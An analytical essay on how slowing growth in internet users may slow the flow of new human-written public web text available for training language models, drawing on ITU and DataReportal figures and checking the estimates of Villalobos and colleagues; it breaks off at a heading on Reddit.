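# Slowing growth in internet users and the amount of new text on the web

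## The question and the argument in outline

In 1990 almost nobody used the internet. By 2026 about 6.3 billion people did, or 76 percent of the world's population, according to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that publishes the standard estimates of internet use (ITU, 2026). Over that period people filled the web with news articles, shop pages, blogs, forum threads and encyclopedia entries. Part of the web's growth came from existing users writing more, and part came from new users starting to write. New users cannot keep arriving at the old pace, because the share of people online cannot exceed 100 percent. Whether this will slow growth in the supply of new text in the late 2020s depends on how much of the past growth came from new users, and on whether anything takes their place.

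The answer matters to developers of language models because the public web is their largest source of training text, as Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) found in *Will we run out of data?*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI that they revised in 2024, that the training sets of notable language models had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. In their summary of the revision, they gave an 80 percent chance that models would use up the whole stock of usable public human text between 2026 and 2032. The web's growth rate has only a small effect on that date. After ten years of growth at 20 percent a year, the web would be about 2.4 times larger than after ten years at 10 percent, but training sets grew by that factor in a single year. The web's growth rate matters more once developers have used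 the existing text, because they can then get more human writing from the web only as fast as people publish it.

### Users, tokens and public text

In the ITU definition that Our World in Data reproduces, an internet user is anyone who has gone online in the last three months, from any place and on any device, including a games machine or a digital television. Someone who watched one video in that time counts the same as someone who posts to a forum every hour. Penetration is the share of a population that meets this definition. Relatively few countries run the household surveys that measure it, and the results can take two years or more to appear, so ITU (2025) fills the gaps with statistical models based on mobile subscriptions, prices and incomes. The surveys also rarely cover children under five, which is one reason to read the totals with some caution.

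Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One token corresponds to about 0.8 English words on average. The exact count varies slightly with the program that splits the text. When Villalobos and colleagues ran three such programs on 1,000 web pages, the averages ranged from 621 to 653 tokens a page, or roughly 500 words.

Public web text is text that anyone can read without logging in, so a crawler, a program that visits pages and copies them, can collect it. Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages, supplies most of the open training sets. Much of what people type never reaches the public web. In 2020 the messaging apps of Facebook's parent company carried 100 billion messages a day. Villalobos and colleagues cite a sample of six million WhatsApp messages that averaged 5.66 words each. At that length, the apps carried about 200 trillion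 words a year, roughly twice the text in all of Common Crawl by their estimate.

### Four factors

The flow of new text is the amount that people put online in one year. Its public part is the product of four numbers:

flow of new public text = population × penetration × output per user × public share

Population times penetration gives the number of users, which is how Our World in Data computes its user counts. Output per user is the year's new text, public and private, divided by the number of users. The public share is the fraction of that output that anyone can read. Multiplying these four factors gives the year's new public text by definition, so any disagreement has to be about how the factors change.

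In round numbers, if three quarters of the world's 8 billion people are online and each puts 50,000 tokens online a year, or about 110 words a day, together they produce 300 trillion tokens a year. This is within the range of 180 to 500 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for 2024. If a sixth of this text is public, people add 50 trillion tokens of public text a year. The sixth is a guess based on comparing Villalobos and colleagues' median estimates of 510 trillion tokens for the pages that search engines index and 3,100 trillion for the whole web, both of which have wide margins of error.

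When each factor changes by a few percent, the growth rates roughly add. If population grows by 1 percent in a year, penetration by 2 percent and output per user by 3 percent, while the public share falls by 1 percent, the rates sum to 5 percent. The exact growth is 5.05 percent, since 1.01 × 1.02 × 1.03 × 0.99 = 1.0505. Adding the rates is inaccurate for large changes. Two factors that each grow by 50 percent raise their product by 125 percent, not 100 percent, so one has to add logarithms instead. Economists call this method "growth accounting".

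The ITU estimates that internet penetration rose from 74 percent in 2025 to 76 percent in 2026. That gain of two percentage points is growth of 2.7 percent, whereas the same gain from a penetration of 10 percent would have been growth of 20 percent. If everyone on Earth came online, the number of users would rise by 32 percent from its 2026 level, and after that it could grow only as fast as the population.

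### Flow and stock

The stock of text is everything online at one moment, which is the sum of all past flows minus whatever has since disappeared. Stock and flow can grow at different rates. Suppose the web holds 100 units of text and people add 10 units every year. The flow has a growth rate of zero, but the stock keeps growing, by a smaller percentage each year because the same 10 units are added to a larger total.

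| Year | Stock, nothing removed | Growth in that year | Stock, 5% removed each year | Growth in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10.0% | 105 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 150 | 7.1% | 123 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 200 | 5.3% | 140 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 300 | 3.4% | 164 | 1.2% |

The right-hand columns allow for sites closing and owners deleting pages. With 5 percent of the stock lost each year, the total rises towards 200 units and levels off there, because 5 percent of 200 is the 10 units that people add each year. Real loss rates are uncertain. Most of the studies that Villalobos and colleagues collected found that between 2 and 16 percent of web links break in a year, although some of the content behind broken links survives at new addresses. They suggest such losses as one explanation for why the number of pages in Google's index showed no upward trend over about a decade, even though people kept publishing.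 Google may also keep its index at a fixed size to limit costs.

A falling growth rate in the total amount of text on the web is therefore no evidence that people are publishing less, or even that their output has stopped growing. The argument about internet adoption is about how much new text people publish in a given period.

### The argument

It has four premises:

1. The number of internet users is growing more slowly than it did.
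2. New users supplied much of the past growth in text.
3. Future newcomers would have written about as much as existing users.
4. Output per user will not rise enough to make up the loss.

It follows that the flow of new public text will grow more slowly than in the past. Suppose, for example, that the number of users used to grow by 8 percent a year and output per user by 2 percent, so the flow grew by about 10 percent a year. If user growth drops to 2 percent and output per user still grows by 2 percent, the flow grows by about 4 percent a year.

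Premise 1 relies on the S-curve, the path that the adoption of a new technology often follows. Adoption is slow at first, then fast, then levels off as it nears a ceiling. Saturation is the stage near the ceiling, when the number of users grows little faster than the population. Anyone who denies the premise has to expect the 2 billion people who are still offline to join quickly enough to keep the growth rate up. In that case, there would be no slowdown in users for the other three premises to apply to.

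If premise 2 is false, growth still slows, but the slowdown is minor. If output per user in the example had instead been growing by 20 percent a year while the number of users grew by 8 percent, the flow of new text would have been growing by about 30 percent a year. It would still grow by about 22 percent after user growth fell to 2 percent. Someone who rejects premise 2 thinks the web grew mainly because each user put more and more text online, and that the number of users mattered little.

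Premise 3 is about the text the web loses because some people will come online later than they would have on the old trend, or not at all. Suppose 100 users write 10 pages each a year, for a total of 1,000. Ten newcomers join and write 2 pages each. The number of users rises by 10 percent, but the amount of new text written each year rises by only 2 percent, and average output falls from 10 pages to 9.3 even though nobody writes less. This is a composition effect, a change in the average that arises because newcomers differ from the people already there. If late adopters are like these ten, their absence lowers the growth in new text by 2 percentage points, not 10. If they would have written more than existing users, the loss would be larger than the head count suggests.

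Someone who denies premise 4 accepts that growth in users is slowing but expects the people already online to produce enough extra text to make up for it. In the first example, output per user would have to grow by 8 percent a year instead of 2 to bring the flow of new text back to its old rate. Villalobos and colleagues hold output per user constant in their projection.

The premises leave out the public share, which amounts to assuming it is fixed, but it can change. If people move their conversations from open forums to closed chat groups, the flow of public text falls even if everybody writes as much as before. If platforms open their archives to crawlers, the public supply rises without anyone writing more. Languages other than English need no separate factor, because the equation covers text in every language. Growth in Hindi or Indonesian text is already included as more users, more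 output per user or a larger public share among the people who write those languages.

All four premises are matters of degree. Each could be half true, and the size of the slowdown would change accordingly.

### Text by people and text by machines

The premises make sense only for text that people write, because a language model can produce text in amounts that have no fixed relation to the number of users. Villalobos and colleagues cite a figure of 100 billion words a day, reportedly generated by OpenAI's models in 2024. That is about as much as five million people would produce by typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day. Most of those words presumably went into private chats, but a good deal of machine text does reach the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained text generated or edited by a model.

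The share is larger in the flow than in the stock. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10 percent of them. Many of those pages dated from before November 2022, when OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. Among the pages published after the release the share was 35 percent, according to the methodology notes of Pew Research Center, which published the study. (The 10 percent is well below the 24 percent of Visokay and colleagues. Language cannot explain the gap, because they found more AI text on English pages than on others; a likelier cause is that they corrected for the pages their detectors missed.)

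With a share of that size, a total that combines human and machine writing can be misleading. Suppose people write 65 of every 100 new pages and models write 35. If the human part then grows by 2 percent in a year and the machine part by 30 percent, the total grows by nearly 12 percent. Someone who counts all pages would see rapid growth and no sign of saturation, even though human writing grew by only 2 percent. Whether premise 4 holds also depends on what is counted. If everything a person publishes with a model's help counts as that person's output, then output per user can rise almost without limit, and the number of users hardly matters.

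The total, including AI-generated text, is the right count for measuring the size of the web or what a reader will find there, but developers looking for training text have reasons to count human-written and AI-generated text separately. Villalobos and colleagues left AI-generated text out of their estimates. In 2024 they judged the evidence for training on it to be mixed: it had worked well in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but models trained repeatedly on model output could drift towards uniform and unrealistic text.

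The two kinds overlap, though. Visokay and colleagues count text as AI-generated even if a model has only revised it. If a local historian writes a page about parish records and asks a chatbot to fix the grammar, that page falls into the same category as one that no person ever read. Subtracting every page in that category would understate how much people are still adding.

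## How many people are online and how fast the number still grows

The first premise of the argument is that the number of internet users is growing more slowly than it did. Comparing two published totals isn't enough to check this, because the standard figures are estimates that the ITU revises every year, sometimes by more than a year's growth.

### How the ITU makes its estimates

Governments send the ITU the results of their household surveys, and the ITU uses models to estimate figures for countries and past years without a survey. Its yearly report, *Measuring digital development* (2025), describes two outside sources that help fill the gaps or check the estimates: the Gallup World Poll and a household survey programme run by UNICEF, the UN children's agency.

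Almost no survey results exist yet for the current year, so the agency predicts the share of people online in each country from that country's past growth and the growth of other countries at a similar level. Statisticians call this "nowcasting". The newest figure is therefore partly a continuation of the old trend, and a sudden stall or surge in adoption would show up only when surveys arrived a year or two later.

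The world figure is the average of the national figures, weighted by population, so a correction in one very large country can change it noticeably. In a country of 1.4 billion people, replacing a modelled estimate with a survey result ten percentage points higher adds 140 million users to the world total.

The estimates are also weak for small children, because the surveys mostly leave them out but the ITU applies the resulting percentages to the whole population. Children under five are roughly 8 percent of humanity. If they count as online at the same rate as everyone else, the world total includes up to half a billion users who are too young to write.

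### The series since 2005

The blog Mr Branding (2025) published a yearly series that matches the 2025 edition for every year in which the ITU's text gives a figure. The last two columns below compare each year with the previous calendar year, even when the table omits that previous year. The bottom two rows come from the 2026 edition, so they can be compared with each other but not with the rows above.

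| Year | Users (billions) | Penetration | Gain in points | Growth of penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.0 | 15.6% | | |
| 2010 | 2.0 | 28.4% | 3.1 | 12.3% |
| 2015 | 3.0 | 39.9% | 2.5 | 6.7% |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 43.6% | 3.7 | 9.3% |
| 2017 | 3.5 | 46.3% | 2.7 | 6.2% |
| 2018 | 3.8 | 49.4% | 3.1 | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 4.2 | 53.9% | 4.5 | 9.1% |
| 2020 | 4.7 | 60.1% | 6.2 | 11.5% |
| 2021 | 5.1 | 63.8% | 3.7 | 6.2% |
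| 2022 | 5.4 | 67.0% | 3.2 | 5.0% |
| 2023 | 5.6 | 69.2% | 2.2 | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 5.8 | 71.2% | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 6.0 | 73.6% | 2.4 | 3.4% |
| 2025 (2026 edition) | 6.1 | 74% | | |
| 2026 (2026 edition) | 6.3 | 76% | about 2 | about 2.7% |

The table shows growth in penetration because the user counts are rounded to 0.1 billion, which is too coarse for calculating yearly growth. The rounded counts rise 27 percent from 2006 to 2007, from 1.1 billion to 1.4 billion, but penetration rose by only 17 percent. Adding population growth, now about 0.9 percent a year, to the growth in penetration gives the growth in users.

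The ITU's growth rates also seem to leave out population growth. The ITU put growth at 3.3 percent in 2025, up from 2.9 percent in 2024. Those rates almost exactly match the rise in the share of people online, whereas the number of users must have grown by a little over 4 percent in 2025. An older ITU text, which AESA Network (2021) reposted, has the same discrepancy. It gives an increase of 17 percent between 2019 and 2021, when 782 million people came online and the total reached 4.9 billion. Adding 782 million users to 4.1 billion is an increase of 19 percent. The 17 percent fits the rise in the share of people online, from about 54 to 63 percent.

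The growth rate for 2026 is uncertain because the published percentages are rounded to whole numbers. A rise from 74 to 76 percent could be a gain of just over one point or just under three, so penetration could have grown by anywhere between 1.3 and 4.1 percent. These figures are too imprecise to determine whether growth sped up or slowed between 2025 and 2026.

### Revisions

ITU (2024) estimated that 5.5 billion people were online in 2024, and ITU (2025) raised that figure to 5.8 billion. The revision of 300 million was larger than the number of people who come online in a typical recent year. Comparing the first estimates for 2024 and 2025 would give an increase of half a billion users in one year, or 9 percent, about twice the rate calculated from the 2025 edition alone.

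Whether growth sped up or slowed between 2023 and 2024 depends on the edition of the ITU's data. In the 2024 edition, the growth rate rose from 2.7 percent in 2023 to 3.4 percent in 2024. In the 2025 edition, it fell from 3.3 to 2.9 percent over the same two years. A change of half a percentage point from one year to the next is too small for these data to establish, and so is the slight acceleration the ITU reported for 2025.

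Revisions have tended to raise the estimates of how many people are online. The estimate for 2021 was first 4.9 billion and is 5.1 billion in the 2025 series. ITU (2026) raised the estimate for 2025 from 6.0 to 6.1 billion and lowered its estimate of the number of people offline from 2.2 to 2.1 billion. If the pattern continues, the current estimate of 6.3 billion will also prove somewhat low.

Figures for parts of the world vary more than the world total. Penetration in low-income countries was 27 percent in the data that Voronoi (2025), a site for data graphics, used in early 2025, but 23 percent in the ITU's 2025 edition and 32 percent in its 2026 edition. The ITU's press material for 2026 gives no revised 2025 figure for this group, so one can only estimate how much of the rise from 23 to 32 percent reflects real growth. The closest guide is the ITU's 2025 growth figure of 7.4 percent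 for the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group. Growth at that rate would have raised penetration from 23 percent to just under 25 percent, and even 17 percent growth, the fastest worldwide since 2005, would have raised it only to 27 percent. At least five of the nine points, and more likely seven, must therefore come from new data or changes in the list of countries. The list can change because the ITU follows the World Bank's income groups, and the World Bank reclassifies countries every year.

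The urban figures have the same problem. The reported share of city dwellers who use the internet fell from 85 percent in the 2025 edition to 82 percent in the 2026 edition, while the rural share rose from 58 to 63 percent. It is unlikely that millions of people in cities stopped using the internet in a year when the number of users worldwide rose by 200 million.

### A second count, with almost no growth

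DataReportal, a website that compiles statistics on internet use, gives a lower total and a much lower growth rate. Its *Digital Around the World* (2026) reports 6.15 billion users at the start of October 2026, or 73.9 percent of the world's population. That is 54 million more than a year earlier, an increase of 0.9 percent. World population grew at about the same rate, so on these figures the share of people online did not rise.

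DataReportal warns against concluding from this that worldwide adoption has already stopped, with 2.17 billion people still offline. User data arrive late, so growth over the latest 12 to 18 months usually looks weaker than it was, and the true rate is probably "meaningfully higher". Other numbers on the same page support the warning. The number of people with a mobile phone grew by 98 million in the year, and the number of active social media accounts grew by 151 million, almost three times the counted increase in internet users. Neither increase proves that the count of internet users is too low, because some people have several accounts and many new phone owners were already online.

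The ITU fills in missing data for the latest year with a prediction based on past growth, which can hide a slowdown, while DataReportal waits for reported data, which makes every recent year look slow at first. The true growth in users in 2026 is probably between DataReportal's 0.9 percent and the roughly 3.6 percent that the ITU's figures imply once population growth is added. The reporting delay matters little over ten years. DataReportal's *Share of internet users in the total population worldwide* (2026) gives 42.8 percent for April 2016 and 73.8 percent for April 2026, which is close to the ITU's trend.

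### What has slowed

The evidence for slowing growth in internet users depends on whether "slowing" means fewer new users each year, a falling percentage growth rate, or adoption nearing its ceiling.

The number of people coming online each year has fallen from its peak to about its earlier level. From 2005 to 2015 the world gained 2 billion users, or 200 million a year. Between 2015 and 2020 the average was about 340 million a year, with the largest gain in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. ITU's *Statistics* (2025) gives 1.3 billion new users for the next five years, or 260 million a year, with most of the decline early in that period. Since 2022 the average has been about 200 million a year, as it was when blogs, Wikipedia and Facebook were spreading.

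The percentage growth rate has fallen substantially. The number of users doubled between 2005 and 2010, growing about 15 percent a year. It then grew about 8 percent a year until 2015, 9 percent until 2020 and 5 percent until 2025, slowing to about 4 percent in the last three years. Much of this decline comes from the larger base, since 200 million new users add 20 percent to 1 billion but only 3 percent to 6 billion. Even if the ITU revised its 2025 figure up to 6.3 billion and left 2020 unchanged, growth over those five years would be 6 percent a year, still well below the earlier rates.

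ITU treats 95 percent penetration as universal because some people may never want to connect. That ceiling seems about right, since penetration in rich countries has essentially stopped growing, at 94 percent in the 2025 edition and 93 percent in the 2026 edition. The world is 19 points short of the ceiling. On an S-curve, the yearly gain in points is largest halfway to the ceiling, which here is about 48 percent. The world passed that level around 2018, and the largest gains came in 2019 and 2020. The fit is loose, partly because the world curve is the sum of many national curves, some flat and some still steep.

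Premise 1 holds if it refers to the growth rate, and there is reason to expect that rate to fall further as internet use approaches a ceiling. If it refers to the number of people who come online each year, that number has declined only in comparison with the unusually high years between 2016 and 2021.

### Who is still offline

Internet use differs more by income than by any other factor. According to ITU, 93 percent of people in high-income countries use the internet in 2026, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries. However, about two thirds of the 2 billion people offline live in middle-income countries, a group that runs from Bangladesh and Nigeria to Brazil and China. Low-income countries hold less than a tenth of the world's people, so they can account for less than a third of those offline, and ITU found that only 4 percent of the people offline in 2025 lived in high-income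 countries.

In its latest regional figures, for 2025, ITU reports that between 88 and 93 percent of people were online in Europe, the Americas and the Commonwealth of Independent States (Russia and several of its neighbours), 77 percent in Asia and the Pacific, 70 percent in the Arab states and 36 percent in Africa. Rates also vary widely within Africa. CircleID's *World Internet Statistics December 2025* (2025) relays DataReportal figures of 26 percent for eastern Africa and 33.5 percent for central Africa. DataReportal notes that most of the people offline live in Southern Asia and Africa.

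The gap in internet use between the least developed countries and the world average stayed about the same, although the number of users grew by 7.4 percent in those countries and 3.3 percent worldwide. Their faster growth started from a much lower level, so it raised the share of people online by 2.3 percentage points, to 34 percent, while the world average rose by 2.4 points.

Country dwellers, women and people outside the 15-to-24 age group are more likely to be offline. For 2026 ITU gives these rates of internet use:

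| Group | Online | Comparison group | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 79% | Women | 74% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 86% | All other ages | 74% |
| Urban residents | 82% | Rural residents | 63% |

If the world has equal numbers of men and women, about 55 percent of the people offline are women. According to ITU, the ratio of the share of women online to the share of men online was 0.92 worldwide in both 2019 and 2025. In Africa it rose from 0.70 to 0.78 over the same period. The 2026 edition gives a world ratio of 0.94, but some of that increase may come from revisions to the data, given what happened to the urban figures.

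The 74 percent for "all other ages" includes both children and old people. Most offline children will start using the internet as they grow up, at least where their families can afford it, but many offline old people never will. Part of the future growth in the share of people online will therefore come from one generation replacing another, which is slow but fairly certain.

### Coverage, price and skills

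Few offline people live out of range of a mobile network. According to ITU's 2026 edition, 97 percent of the world's population lives within range of at least a 3G signal, the oldest type that counts as mobile broadband. The remaining 3 percent are about 250 million people. Even if all of them are offline, seven out of eight people without internet access live within range of a signal.

GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, calls this difference the "usage gap", the share of people who are covered by a mobile broadband network but do not use mobile internet. The "coverage gap" is the share who are not covered by any such network. *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (allAfrica, 2026) reports from GSMA's index for the continent that networks cover 92 percent of Africa's population and that 28 percent of the population use mobile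 internet on their own device. The usage gap is therefore 64 percent and the coverage gap 8 percent.

GSMA's 28 percent is lower than the ITU's 36 percent for Africa partly because the definitions differ. Someone who reads the news on a brother's phone or in an internet café is an internet user to the ITU but falls into GSMA's usage gap. (The two organisations also draw the region's borders differently.)

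According to ITU, network coverage passed 90 percent of the world's population in 2018 and had gained only six more percentage points by 2025. Over the same period, the share of people online rose from 49 to 74 percent. Most of the new users must therefore have come from places that already had a signal, and further growth depends mainly on whether people in such places can afford to go online and want to.

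Many people who are still offline cannot afford internet access. According to the ITU, the median price worldwide of the cheapest mobile plan with at least 5 gigabytes of data a month is 1.2 percent of average national income per head, below the 2 percent target set by a UN-backed commission. In the least developed countries, the median is 6.1 percent. These percentages understate the burden on people who are still offline, because they tend to earn less than their country's average. The phone is a separate expense. In low-income countries, only 57 percent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, and many of those phones can only make calls. In Africa, 66 percent owned a phone in 2025, but just 36 percent were online.

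GSMA lists weak digital skills and a shortage of local content and services, along with the cost of devices, as major barriers to internet use in Africa. Skills and local content are harder to measure than prices. ITU has comparable data on skill levels from only 48 countries. Among the eight countries that reported an overall level, the share of internet users with at least basic skills ranged from 16 to 74 percent. The data don't cover people who are offline, so it is unclear how many of them would start using the internet if it were free.

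### Users in 2030 and 2032

Projecting the number of users requires figures for population and penetration, and population is easier to project. The shares DataReportal publishes imply a world population of about 8.32 billion in October 2026. A similar calculation from figures in POTs and PANs' *World Internet Statistics December 2025* (2025) gives about 8.25 billion a year earlier, so the population is growing by 0.9 percent a year. Population growth has been slowing for decades. If it is 0.8 percent a year from now on, the world will have about 8.6 billion people in 2030 and 8.7 billion in 2032.

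Penetration could follow several paths from its present 76 percent. In the low case below it gains one point a year, about half the recent pace. In the high case it keeps gaining 2.2 points a year, the average for 2023 to 2025. The middle case is an S-curve with a ceiling of 95 percent, from the same family as the curve that Villalobos and colleagues use in their projection. On such a curve the growth rate of penetration is a constant multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling still to be filled:

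growth rate of penetration = r × (1 − penetration ÷ ceiling)

Internet penetration averaged about 70 percent between 2022 and 2025, which left 26 percent of the ceiling unfilled, and grew by about 3.1 percent a year. Dividing 3.1 by 0.26 gives an r of about 12 percent. At today's 76 percent, a fifth of the ceiling is unfilled, so penetration should grow by about 2.4 percent over the next year. At 85 percent, it would grow by 1.3 percent.

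| Case | Penetration 2030 | Users 2030 | Penetration 2032 | Users 2032 | Growth in users per year, 2026–2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: one point a year | 80% | 6.9 billion | 82% | 7.2 billion | 2.1% |
| Middle: S-curve | 82% | 7.1 billion | 85% | 7.4 billion | 2.6% |
| High: 2.2 points a year | 85% | 7.3 billion | 89% | 7.8 billion | 3.5% |

In all three cases, the number of users grows more slowly than it did from 2020 to 2025, when it rose 5 percent a year. The middle case adds about 180 million people a year, not far below the recent 200 million. DataReportal's latest figures, if complete, would suggest that the share of people online will stay at 76 percent. In that case, population growth alone would bring the number of users to 6.5 billion in 2030 and 6.6 billion in 2032.

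The middle case is sensitive to the years used to estimate r. The period from 2015 to 2020 gives about 17 percent instead of 12, which would bring penetration to 87 percent in 2032. The starting point is also uncertain. Another revision like the one for 2024 would shift every total by 0.3 billion, half the gap between the low and high cases for 2032.

The high case would require large gains in the poorest regions. Suppose the ITU's Africa region has about a sixth of the world's people by 2032. For world penetration to reach 89 percent, the other regions would have to average 95 percent, the level that the ITU treats as universal, and Africa would have to go from 36 percent in 2025 to about 60 percent. Population is also growing fastest in the countries where the smallest share of people is online. As those countries make up more of the world's population, they pull the average down unless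 adoption there speeds up.

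## A model in which text grows with the number of users

Villalobos and colleagues formalized the argument about slowing adoption in their "internet population" model, in which the text people put online in a year is proportional to the number of internet users. Once adoption levels off, new text can grow only as fast as the population. They introduced the model in the October 2022 version of their paper and kept it in the June 2024 revision. They base their forecast of when developers will run out of text on a separate estimate of the pages that search engines index, and use the internet population model to check that estimate.

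### The formula

The model starts from the amount of text uploaded in 2024 and scales it by the number of users:

text in year y = text in 2024 × users in year y ÷ users in 2024

For the number of users, Villalobos and colleagues take population from United Nations projections and penetration from a sigmoid, the usual formula for an S-curve:

penetration in year y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.15 × (y − 2016)))

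The constant e is about 2.718. For 2016 the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, so 2016 is the midpoint, when half the world is online. For 2026 the exponent is −0.15 × 10, or −1.5. Since e^−1.5 is 0.223, the formula gives 1 ÷ 1.223, which means 82 percent of the world is online.

The 0.15 sets how steep the curve is. Penetration grows by nearly 15 percent a year when almost everyone is offline, by 7.5 percent a year at the midpoint, and hardly at all when almost everyone is online. The 0.15 corresponds to r in the middle projection for 2032, where r was 12 percent and the ceiling was 95 percent instead of 100.

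The stock is the sum of the yearly amounts since 1950, when the curve is practically at zero. The curve puts 2 percent of people online in 1990, which is far too many, but the years before 1990 contribute less than 1 percent of the total. The sum includes pages that have since disappeared, so it measures everything people have ever uploaded. If 5 percent of the text vanished every year, the amount online today would be about 30 percent smaller than the sum.

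The model uses data only for the first premise of the argument, that user growth is slowing. The other three follow from its assumption that output per user is constant. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that output varies between countries and over time, but hold it constant to keep the estimate tractable. The model therefore estimates how large the slowdown would be if the premises hold. A close match between its curve and the number of users is not evidence that the amount of text grows with the number of users.

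### Results for the flow and the stock

The 2024 version estimates that 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text were uploaded that year. With 5.8 billion users in 2024, that is 31,000 to 86,000 tokens each, or roughly 70 to 190 words a day. The 2022 version assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words per user a year, noting that five ten-word text messages a day come to almost 20,000 words a year and that a professional writer can produce a 100,000-word book in six months.

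The 2024 version estimates the stock at 3,100 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval of 1,900 to 5,200 trillion. The formula roughly reproduces this estimate. The modelled users for every year to 2024 add up to about 72 billion person-years of internet use, or 11.5 times the number of users in 2024. Multiplying 11.5 by 300 trillion tokens, the geometric middle of the yearly range, gives about 3,450 trillion. More than half of those person-years fall after 2016, so in this model people uploaded most of the text in the stock after that year.

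The growth rates below come from the formula, using population growth of 1.1 percent in 2016, 0.9 percent in 2026 and 0.8 percent in 2032.

| Year | Penetration in the model | Growth of penetration | Growth of users and of yearly text | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% | 7.5% | 8.6% | 12% |
| 2026 | 82% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 8% |
| 2032 | 92% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 6% |

The growth rate of the text produced each year falls by more than half between 2016 and 2026, and by 2032 it is under a quarter of its 2016 level. Growth in the total stock of text slows much less, because each year's text is still large compared with all the text from earlier years.

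The 2022 version reported growth only for the stock. It used several methods besides the user formula, including estimates of recorded speech and of the output of popular platforms, and found that the stock of language data was growing by about 7 percent a year and that this growth would slow to about 1 percent by 2100. The user formula alone gives nearly the same rate for 2100. By then, with about 10 billion people, almost all online, the amount of text produced each year has stopped growing and adds about 1.3 percent to the stock. Much of the fall from 7 percent to 1 percent therefore occurs because each year's text is added to a larger stock.

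### Where the yearly total comes from

Villalobos and colleagues derive the range of 180 to 500 trillion from user statistics for major platforms. Their appendix covers Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and includes Reddit, a public discussion site, as a sanity check. For each platform, they multiply the number of posts by an average length. Several of the results do not follow from the inputs printed beside them.

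| Platform | Inputs | Stated tokens per year | Product of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3 billion users, each with 1 post of 60 tokens and 5 comments of 26 tokens a month | 10 trillion | 6.8 trillion |
| Instagram | 66,000 posts a minute of 8 to 16 tokens | 0.8 trillion | 0.3 to 0.6 trillion |
| Twitter | 300 million users, each with 1.3 posts a day of 7 tokens | 1.5 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
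| Reddit | 60,000 posts a day of 48 tokens and 500,000 comments of 21 tokens | 75 billion | 5 billion |

The Instagram entry also has the wrong unit. The paper converts 66,000 posts a minute to about 100 million a year, but that is roughly the number per day.

The Reddit figures are furthest apart, by a factor of 15. The inputs are wrong, and the stated result is about right. For its daily counts, the paper cites *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* by Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), which describes an archive of Reddit's posts and comments. That source reports 5 million comments and over 500,000 posts a day by April 2019, about ten times the numbers that Villalobos and colleagues print. At the same average lengths, those counts come to 47 billion tokens a year. Reddit's own totals for 2020, reported in VICE's *Reddit's 2020 Year in Review stats are depressing* (2020), were 303 million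 posts and 2 billion comments by early November, which works out at 65 to 70 billion tokens for the full year. By 2022 the site had reached 430 million posts and more than 2.5 billion comments a year, according to Morris (2022), or about 73 billion tokens.

Even at the stated values, the four platforms produce only about 12 trillion tokens a year, a few percent of the 180 to 500 trillion. The rest has to come from scaling up to all sites and from private messages. To scale up, Villalobos and colleagues divide each platform's text by its share of web traffic, which assumes that a site's text is proportional to its visits. Facebook has 3.6 percent of traffic and an estimated 100 trillion tokens accumulated over ten years, which implies roughly 3,000 trillion for all sites. Reddit has 0.44 percent of traffic and 600 billion tokens, which implies 140 trillion, about a twentieth as much. The geometric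 mean of the estimates from the four platforms is 760 trillion, which they expect to be accurate only to an order of magnitude.

For messaging apps the paper estimates 165 trillion tokens a year, counting 4.5 tokens for each of the 100 billion daily messages. But the average message has 5.66 words, or 7.1 tokens, so the paper seems to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round, and the yearly total should be about 260 trillion. This error makes the estimate too low, while those for Facebook, Instagram and Twitter make theirs too high. Applying the traffic method to the yearly figures and adding the messages gives about 240 trillion tokens with the printed results and about 310 trillion with corrected ones. Both totals fall within the wide range of 180 to 500 trillion, so the errors do not seriously undermine it.

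The estimate depends more on which text is counted. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that 10 percent of all emails might be unique and contain 50 words each. Email alone would then amount to 625 trillion tokens a year, which is above the top of the range for all text uploaded.

The 180 to 500 trillion tokens a year and the stock of 3,100 trillion include both public and private text. Messages make up at least half of each total, and much of the rest is on Facebook and other sites that limit what people can read without an account. Villalobos and colleagues treat the stock as an upper bound on the indexed web, the part that search engines cover. The growth rates apply to public web text only if the public share stays constant.

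### The curve against later data

The curve fits the early years well. It gives a penetration of 16 percent for 2005 and 29 percent for 2010, both within a point of the ITU's figures. From 2015 on it is four to six points too high, mainly because its midpoint is too early. For 2026 it gives 82 percent, against the ITU's 76, which the curve passed in 2023. In the ITU's current series, half the world was online in about 2018, two years later than in the formula. Moving the midpoint to the middle of 2017 and lowering the steepness from 0.15 to 0.135 brings the curve within two and a half points of the ITU's series from 2005 to 2026.

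The six-point error largely cancels out of the projection, because the model scales text by the ratio of users in one year to users in another. A curve that is too high by the same proportion in both years still gives the right ratio. The curve's growth rates are close to the ITU's. The number of users on the curve grows by 3.6 percent in 2026, the same rate that the ITU's rounded figures imply. From 2026 to 2032, penetration rises by 12 percent both on the curve (from 82 to 92 percent) and in the middle projection from the ITU's data (from 76 to 85 percent).

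The agreement is partly luck. The published curve is further along than actual adoption, which lowers its growth rate, but it is also steeper and has a higher ceiling, which raises the rate. If adoption stalled at 80 percent because people in the poorest countries could not afford to connect, the formula could not reproduce this, since it always ends with everyone online.

### The test on Reddit

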